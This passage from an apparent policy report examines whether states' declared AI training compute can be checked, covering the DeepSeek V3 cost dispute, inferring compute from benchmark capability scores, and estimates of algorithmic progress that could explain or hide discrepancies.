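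The cost of developing the teacher models would be far larger, and it is relevant to whether anyone could repeat DeepSeek's result from scratch for $5.6 million. But American companies did that training on their own machines for their own purposes, so leaving it out does not make DeepSeek's statement about its own chip-hours false.

The release dates also weaken the agencies' argument. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released the first versions of both. Those eight could have contributed to later updates, but not to the training run whose cost DeepSeek reported in December 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were already available by then, so the list does not rule out distillation for the original models.

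DeepSeek had partly addressed the issue a year earlier. *DeepSeek-R1* states that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which the base model may have learned from indirectly. The statement covers only pre-training, so it does not rule out the use of foreign models' outputs in post-training.

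DeepSeek has made no known public reply to the advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies had responded to requests for comment. The Chinese government replied in general terms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as common practice, including among American companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, observes that the foreign ministry did not address any of the allegations about particular companies. Neither ministry's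 reply defended the $5.6 million figure.

### Was V3 too good for its compute?

The case would be a success for inference from capabilities if V3's performance had shown that its declared compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was too low. Epoch AI explains that people doubted this figure partly because Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks. An observer who assumed that DeepSeek was no more efficient than Meta would conclude that V3 had needed more than twice its declared compute.

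Other comparisons make the gap look bigger. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every other open model, including Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That comparison gives a compute discrepancy of more than 11. Epoch still considered under-reporting implausible. It attributed V3's lead over Llama 3 70B to algorithmic progress, because the Llama model lacked many of V3's design improvements, and thought better data might also have contributed.

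Amodei compared V3 with a closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reasoned in terms of cost:

1. The cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold each year.
2. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote his essay in January 2025, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was not as good as Sonnet, and Amodei generously put the difference at a factor of two in cost.
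4. A model like V3 should therefore have cost up to about eight times less than Sonnet.

Amodei said Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". Eight times DeepSeek's $5.576 million is about $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than that, V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. Amodei concluded that V3 was at best on trend and probably behind it.

The argument depends heavily on the first step, which Amodei describes as a guess. His team's published estimate from 2020 was 1.68-fold a year, though it did not cover hardware or engineering efficiency, and he believed that progress had since accelerated. At the older rate, a model like V3 should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet. If Sonnet cost, say, $30 million, V3 would have cost a little over half the expected amount. Amodei also had a commercial reason to make a competitor's achievement look ordinary. Still, even at this slower rate, the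 unexplained gap is small enough for one company's engineering to account for it.

The capability of DeepSeek's models raised suspicion, but it never became evidence of a false declaration. The people who worked through the comparison most carefully found DeepSeek's figure believable. Wang did not derive his figure of 50,000 H100s from his company's tests, which had found that R1 could compete with the best American models. He presented the figure as something he understood to be true. The more detailed allegations about hardware came from chip analysts and American officials.

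Nobody has established that DeepSeek misstated the compute used to train V3 or R1. The declaration has passed the checks that outsiders could make, but no inspector has compared it with the company's logs or electricity use, and a moderate understatement could have escaped notice. If DeepSeek had used twice the compute it declared for V3, it would have been about six times as efficient as Meta was with Llama 3.1 405B, instead of 11 times, and nobody could have determined from the benchmark results which figure was true.

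## How is training compute estimated from benchmark scores?

Each comparison of V3 with another model used a single reference, so the compute discrepancy ranged from about 2 to 11 depending on which model the analyst picked. An estimate based on many models and tests is less arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents a method of this kind for measuring the speed of AI progress. An inspector could run the same formulas in reverse to estimate compute.

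### Putting models on one scale

Models rarely take the same tests. Old benchmarks become too easy to separate the best models, and new ones are so hard that older models score close to zero. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and assumed that a single formula could describe all of them:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Far above or below that point, the curve is nearly flat, so the score gives little information about how strong or weak the model is.

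A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. This works because different models took some of the same tests. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 put all three tests on one scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has 2.65.

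This formula does not use compute, which is useful for verification because a capability score that depended on compute figures could not be used to test them.

Epoch AI regularly updates a version of these scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the same formula with a newer fitting method that gives each model a range of plausible scores as well as an average. The index includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

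A benchmark's slope affects how quickly its expected score rises with a model's ECI. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, are equally difficult, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

### Getting from capability to compute

The index stops at capability. To reach compute, an inspector needs the second formula from Ho and colleagues:

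C = k log F + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, and log is the natural logarithm. The slope k measures how much capability increases as training compute multiplies. The constant b stands for everything that gets more capability out of the same compute, such as better methods and data.

Finding k requires models that differ only in compute. Ho and colleagues used three families from Meta, each with four models trained on the same recipe. Within a family, b stays the same, so a plot of C against log F should give a straight line with slope k. The slope was 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, averaging 0.168. At the average slope, doubling the compute adds about 0.12 to the capability score, and a tenfold increase adds about 0.39.

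Solving the formula for compute gives:

F = exp((C − b) / k)

To check a declaration, it is easier to start from the gap ΔC between the model's capability score and the score that its declared compute predicts:

compute discrepancy = exp(ΔC / k)

Suppose the declared compute predicts a score of 2.0 and the model reaches 2.2. With k = 0.168, the discrepancy is a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.168), or about 3.3. A gap of 0.2 is small. The best models gained about that much in four and a half months, and the ten strongest models in the study all lay within roughly 0.2 of each other.

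The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Value of k | Source | Discrepancy for a gap of 0.2 | Discrepancy for a gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Llama 2 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 0.18 | Llama | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.168 | Average | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| 0.12 | Llama 3.1 | 5.3 | 28 |

Because the gap is in the exponent, doubling it squares the discrepancy, and the estimates from different values of k move further apart. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 value, which is much lower than the other two for reasons they could not identify, but they found no good reason to exclude it. They also fitted one line through every model with a compute estimate and got k = 0.22, which would turn a gap of 0.2 into a 2.5-fold discrepancy. This k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods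 to compute.

The Llama models are also fairly small by current standards. The largest took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 12 times as much. Ho and colleagues assume that k is the same at every scale and say they lacked the data to test this.

The constant b is harder to deal with than k, because the formula is one equation and both b and F are unknown. Ho and colleagues took F from existing compute figures and solved for b, whereas an inspector would have to assume b to solve for F. If a model scores 0.2 above expectation, it may have used 3.3 times its declared compute, or its developer may have declared honestly and have a b that is 0.2 higher than other developers'. Even if the inspector takes b from other models of about the same date, they need to know how much b varies among honest developers.

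### How much honest developers differ

Epoch tested a more direct version of the method. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it could work out from their published size and training data. It then hid one model at a time, estimated that model's compute from each of its scores, and took the median of these estimates.

| Model | Compute from published details (FLOP) | Compute from benchmark scores (FLOP) | Ratio |
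|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5.0, so the factor of 3.3 in the worked example is well within the method's ordinary error. Such an error could matter in law for Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, because its scores imply more training compute than the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while its published details imply less. An inspector who applied this method in 2024 to DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, would have had grounds for suspicion months before anyone argued about the $5.6 million.

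The spread is much wider in a larger sample. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It predicted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its compute, release period and developer, and then measured the variation these factors did not explain. Even among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of this remaining variation was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th.

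If that spread is roughly symmetric, one model in ten gets at least six times as much out of its compute as is typical for its developer and period. An inspector who investigated every discrepancy above 5 would then investigate more than a tenth of honest models. Some of the spread must be noise from relying on a single benchmark, which is a good reason to combine many.

Companies also differ in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. By this measure, DeepSeek's models were not exceptionally efficient, which fits the conclusion that V3's declared compute was believable.

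The method should work better for the strongest models, which would matter most to an agreement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and find the largest efficiency gaps among small models. However, their frontier figure comes from breaking down the scores of only two models, the best at the start and end of the period they studied.

There are also large exceptions at the frontier. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and that GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. They use the pair to warn against reading too much into individual models, since a fivefold gain every month would compound to about 240 million-fold in a year. If an inspector had used Grok 4 as the reference and OpenAI had declared GPT-5's compute truthfully, the discrepancy would have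 been 5 had the two models' capability scores been equal. GPT-5's score was 0.14 higher, which raises the discrepancy to more than 11 with k = 0.168.

The formula very likely gives the wrong answer about which of two OpenAI models took more compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. GPT-5's capability score is 0.56 higher, so the formula implies that it took 28 times as much compute, or 16 to 106 times as much with the other values of k. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason, which used little compute compared with pre-training. In the formula, this improvement corresponds to a jump in b within one company in half a year.

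### Other reasons for a surprisingly high score

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. To test for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had published results with benchmarks that none of them had used. Models came out 0.12 higher on the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, since random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large. But a model also gains 0.12 from a doubling of compute, so a developer that tuned its model to this extent could look as if it had hidden half of its training compute.

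Contamination, where benchmark questions end up in the training data, has a similar effect because the model may have memorised answers it couldn't have worked out. An outsider usually can't rule this out. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 models and model groups with published weights, and found no case where the developer had disclosed enough about the overlap between training data and tests to meet the study's criterion. Some developers had reported checks on selected benchmarks, but not on all the relevant ones.

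A single capability score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering. Its *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering in September 2026. A rough comparison of the two scales suggests that one ECI point corresponds to about a quarter more compute, so an inspector who tested Astra only on mathematics would infer nearly four times as much compute as one who tested it only on software engineering. The choice of subject also affects the scatter. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on a mathematics benchmark, the efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles grew from 41-fold to 186-fold.

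Specialisation can also hide compute. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. A general index might therefore fail to reveal that a state had secretly trained a large model for cyber operations.

The formula fails for distilled models, because the student's capability reflects compute that went into the teacher. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their main analysis. They say they could not always identify them, since developers often don't reveal how they made a model, and suggest that OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. When they put the distilled models back and added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the average k barely changed, to 0.1625. Distillation may thus have little effect on the estimate of k, but a distilled model can still lie far above the line. An inspector has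 to know that a model was not distilled before trusting its estimate, and benchmark scores don't provide that information.

### Compute spent while answering

A model can also score higher by doing more computation while answering each question. This computation, called inference compute, is not part of the training compute that the formula estimates.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The team, at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with far more tokens than testers usually allow. A model that was running out of space in its context window could replace its earlier work with a summary, and it could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half of the runs, the model was told after each submission whether the answer was right. A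 task counted as solved if any submission was correct.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
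| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the budgets were already large. The average gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because the gain varied greatly between models and the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

Extra attempts also made a large difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, they raised the share of solved tasks by 9.3 percentage points when the model got no feedback and by 25.2 when it was told whether each answer was right. A published score is therefore of little use unless the developer also reports how many attempts the model had and what feedback it got between them.

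In the middle of the curve, a 12-point gain corresponds to about 6 ECI points at WeirdML's slope and a little over 2 at ARC-AGI's. If a model gained that much on every benchmark, its inferred training compute would rise by a factor of nearly 4 using WeirdML's slope and about 1.7 using ARC-AGI's. A real capability score would rise less, because many benchmarks hardly respond to a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budget, over a wide range of budgets. An inspector with access to the models could do this, which would stop a developer from making its model look weaker or stronger by choosing the test conditions. But some error would remain, because newer models usually made better use of large budgets than older ones, so the gap between a new model and an older reference model depends on the budget the inspector picks. Ho and colleagues kept the highest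 score whenever a model had results from several test set-ups, so their data already contain some of this error.

Epoch avoids the problem by not estimating the compute of reasoning models from their scores. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so Epoch considers the method unsuitable for the models that would matter most for an agreement.

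### Too few models of known compute

Better statistics could reduce some of these errors, but only if analysts had enough recent models with known training compute to fit the curves. Measuring a model's capability is easier than converting that measurement into compute. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1 a 90% range of 140.9 to 143.7 on the index, which spans slightly less than a factor of 2 in compute. The range for o1-mini, which was tested less thoroughly, spans about a factor of 3.

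Compute figures are much scarcer. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, with data to about mid-2025, contains 33 entries, and Epoch rates its compute estimate as highly precise for only nine of them. None of the nine comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For several of the others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, Epoch derived the compute figure from benchmark scores, so using those models to calibrate the formula would be circular.

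Developers disclose little about training compute. Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, reports that frontier laboratories have stopped publishing parameter counts, which the simplest compute formula requires. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI companies, lists training compute among the subjects they are most opaque about, and the index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Disclosure is only slightly better for openly published models. Islam and Zaman found that two of their 41 entries met the criterion for disclosing the compute of the final training run, although some of the others gave partial information such as chip-hours.

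The reference models are also unrepresentative, because all the models in Epoch's hidden-compute test have open weights. Epoch cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to benchmarks. If so, the reference models look more capable for their compute than they are. An untuned closed model would then seem to have needed less compute than it did, and an inspector could miss concealed training.

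An agreement that required declarations would produce many more compute figures, but these are the figures the inspector is supposed to check. Suppose a state reported only a third of the compute it used for each model it declared. Its models would still lie on a straight line with the same k, because dividing every value of F by the same number only shifts the line sideways. The only visible change would be a b about 0.18 higher than the true one, which the state could attribute to the skill of its engineers.

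## How much can better algorithms and data add without more compute?

A state that declares only a third of the compute it used to train a model can claim that more efficient training explains the model's capabilities, provided that a threefold gain in efficiency is believable. That depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Published central estimates range from a factor of about 3 to about 60 per year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites this range in arguing that compute thresholds will have to come down.

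### Estimates of the yearly rate

The most cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the study used 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year and attributes it to a 2024 study, probably this one.

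The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since it covers only the period before reasoning models and leaves out post-training. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption could badly bias the result. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, accepted in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

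Capability scores give a higher estimate. Ho and colleagues held the slope k of their capability-to-compute formula at 0.168 and measured how fast b, the part of a capability score that compute doesn't explain, rose among the leading models. It rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a yearly gain of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or a factor of about 6. The estimate again depends on which Llama family is used to set k. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Following the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, raised the central estimate to 9.

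Aaron Scher, who was lead author on the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, estimated algorithmic progress more directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For scores at five-point intervals on the index, he picked out each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score fell.

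The median of these rates was 16 times a year, and an average weighted toward the scores Scher trusted most was 57, which he rounded to 60. But the rates for individual scores ranged from 2 to 30,000, and each line was based on at most eight models. Scher forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on benchmarks. A tenfold saving in that time works out to about fortyfold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it uses extra compute when people run it, which offsets some of the saving in training.

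### The dispute over Scher's estimate

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of Ho and colleagues' work on capability scores, challenged the result in an online discussion with Scher. He suspected that it was largely due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach some score, the next developer to match it will seem to have made a large gain in efficiency. Scher reran the analysis without either model and got a weighted average of 44, down from 57, and the same median of 16. Shah withdrew the claim, though he thought the drop in the average was large for the removal of two models.

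Scher himself found a clear case of the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and had similar scores, but its estimated compute was about a tenth as large, a gap too big to be explained by a week of progress in algorithms.

When Scher kept only the most reliable compute figures, the rates ranged from 1.2 to 19,000. Shah also thought this spread showed that the method didn't work. Scher replied that it was a reason to distrust any single rate, but that most of the rates were still well above 3.

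They disagreed more fundamentally about reasoning models. Shah argued that later models seem to need little training compute partly because developers tune them to benchmarks, and partly because they do more computation while answering. Scher accepted the point about benchmarks, but he counted reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, like a better model design. He also thought the cost of running a model mattered little to someone who wanted a dangerous capability. Shah's argument is stronger for verification, because an inspector is trying to infer training compute alone.

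Scher and Shah ended up with similar forecasts of the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year later. That model, from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher forecast 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and Shah forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a reduction of about 13-fold. Shah agreed that 3 times a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

### Typical developers and the most efficient ones

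Much of the disagreement between the estimates arises because some track a developer of average skill, while others track the record for the least training compute used to reach a given capability. The record improves faster than the average developer does because a different company can set it each time.

Mertens and colleagues measured two kinds of efficiency gain in one dataset. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or 3- to 4-fold a year. Over roughly the same period, the least compute any major developer used to score 15% fell 50-fold, or at least 6-fold a year. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

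There is also evidence of much slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest scores that models usually reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, leaving out the most extreme results. They fitted these limits to earlier models and tested them on later ones. The old limits still held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%, while the limit for mathematics kept rising. This is hard to reconcile with a general fall of 10 times a year or more in the compute needed for a given score. It also suggests that an inspector should be more willing to accept better algorithms or data as the explanation for a surprisingly high score in mathematics than in other subjects.

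| Source | What it follows | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3 to 4 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, capability scores | Most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, capability scores | Models with the highest b | 9 | 3 to 40 |
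| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI (Scher's median and average) | Cheapest model at each score | 16 and 60 | 2 to 30,000 |
| MIRI (Scher's forecast) | Catch-up progress in the next year | 20 | 2 to 200 |

An inspector has to allow for the best honest developer rather than the average one. This makes the estimates in the lower half of the table more relevant, but they are also the least reliable.

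*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates an improvement of about 3 times a year, but in the cost of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This doesn't confirm the 2024 estimate, because a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train.

### Why catch-up progress matters for a state that is behind

Catch-up progress begins once somebody has reached a capability. Frontier progress is the amount by which better methods raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute. It is much harder to measure than catch-up progress, because it requires knowing how well older methods would have worked with today's compute, and usually nobody has tested that.

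A follower has the advantage of knowing that the goal is reachable, and it can read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff, or train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, including its base model, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of its very rough guess for o1.

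If a state is behind, its new models will mostly match capabilities that foreign models already have. The inspector can then start from the date of the matching foreign model and perhaps its training compute. The catch-up rate determines how much less compute an honest developer could have needed.

The catch-up rate also implies how far an honest state should trail the leader. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models grows about 5 times a year. Suppose a state has a tenth of the leader's current training compute. The leader's older models took less compute to train, and matching them now takes less than it did then, so the growth rate and the catch-up rate multiply. The state should trail by about ten months if the catch-up rate is 3 times a year, eight months if it is 6, and five months if it is 60. If a state declared a tenth of the leader's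 compute but stayed only a few weeks behind for long, the ordinary trend would be hard to accept as the explanation. Epoch doubts that new methods, copying and distillation together could close a tenfold gap, though it doesn't rule it out.

### Most of the historical gain came with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that most efficiency gains probably do not apply equally to every training run, contrary to the assumption behind the estimates so far.

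"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" examines which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. Its experiments replaced components of a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes tested, including the switch to Transformers from an earlier design called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for untested changes, such as mixture-of-experts models and better data, brought the total to about 76.

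That left a factor of almost 300 to explain. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for most of it by training models of different sizes. They describe the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where a developer using the new method needs only C / f(C) to match what the old method achieves with compute C. If f is constant, the method saves the same proportion at every scale. The saving from switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one, which takes more compute to reach.

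Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the gains are:

- 352-fold from the switch to Transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text
- 2.6-fold from the improvements that do not depend on scale

The product is about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes account for 88% of the gain. The largest models in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude of compute.

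*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as pre-training progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier.

Suppose a state declares 10²³ FLOP for a model that others needed 10²⁵ FLOP to match, and says its engineers invented a better design. The experiments give an inspector two reasons to doubt this. First, ordinary improvements have each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their gains partly overlap, so the state would need an advance as large as the Transformer to explain the hundredfold difference. Second, the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, and if the new design's did too, it would be smaller at the declared 10²³ FLOP than in a larger run.

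Such a design would also be hard to find without a lot of compute because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, a method whose benefit grows with scale may look unremarkable in small tests. The inspector can therefore ask to see the experiments. The state's explanation becomes much weaker if it has none to show, but a large number of experiments may have used compute that it should have declared.

This argument works best against claims of a hundredfold saving in compute. It is little help in judging a saving of 3 or 5 times in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far larger than anything Gundlach and colleagues tested or extrapolated to. The experiments also leave out reasoning, which Epoch AI had earlier described as an improvement as big as the Transformer on some benchmarks, equivalent to roughly ten times the pre-training compute.

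Scale dependence also makes the historical rates a misleading guide to what a developer can gain next. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last but with no new inventions. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but remains constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers. An inspector's reference model is nearly always a recent Transformer, which already benefits from the old inventions, so a state can't gain from them again.

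### Gains from better data

Anson Ho estimated that models become 10 times more efficient each year, but he found this hard to believe when he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. They came out almost six years apart, so the estimate implies that V3 is about a million times more efficient, yet their designs are not that different. Scale may be part of the explanation, and data is probably another part.

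The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter and rewrite text, generate more with other models and pay experts to write examples, all aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. Ho finds the argument persuasive but isn't sure that better data explains most of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

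Nanochat, a small project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware better, 5 from better algorithms and 8 from better data.

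Only the last two reduce the number of FLOP, together by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 times a year. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5 times a year. The breakdown is guesswork, but the distinction between saving money and saving FLOP is important for an agreement that counts FLOP. Cheaper chips and higher utilisation can greatly reduce a model's cost without creating a compute discrepancy, so a state can't use them to explain one. The post suggests that Amodei's guess of fourfold yearly progress probably includes some savings of this kind.

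A state could more easily explain away a discrepancy by claiming better data than by claiming a better design, because better data helps small training runs as well as large ones and an outsider can't see it in the weights. But an inspector with access to the data can test the claim by training small models on it and on public data and comparing the results. Researchers have already compared public datasets this way, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues report that most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while the creators of a newer one claimed a tenfold gain. If a state's data were only twice as efficient as the best public dataset, it could not account for a tenfold discrepancy.

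### How large an allowance should an inspector make?

A yearly rate r turns into an allowance, meaning the factor by which an honest developer's compute could have fallen in the t months since a capability first appeared:

allowance = r^(t/12)

| Yearly rate | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 | 36 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 20 | 400 |
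| 60 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 60 | 3,600 |

In the earlier example, a state declares 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model as good as those that others trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a discrepancy of a factor of 5. If the others reached that capability six months earlier, efficiency gains of 3× per year leave a factor of 2.9 unexplained, and gains of 6× per year leave a factor of 2. Gains of 60× per year would account for the whole discrepancy, because an honest developer could have trained the model with 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

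A lying state could exploit the same allowance. Suppose its engineers have made no progress and it trains the model with the full 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector who accepts a rate of 60 would have to let it declare 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after six months. After a year, it could declare 1.7 × 10²³ and appear to be well under a limit of 10²⁴. An honest developer would need about 25 months to achieve a tenfold saving at a rate of 3, 15 months at a rate of 6, and less than 7 months at a rate of 60, after which the inspector could not distinguish a tenfold understatement from ordinary progress.

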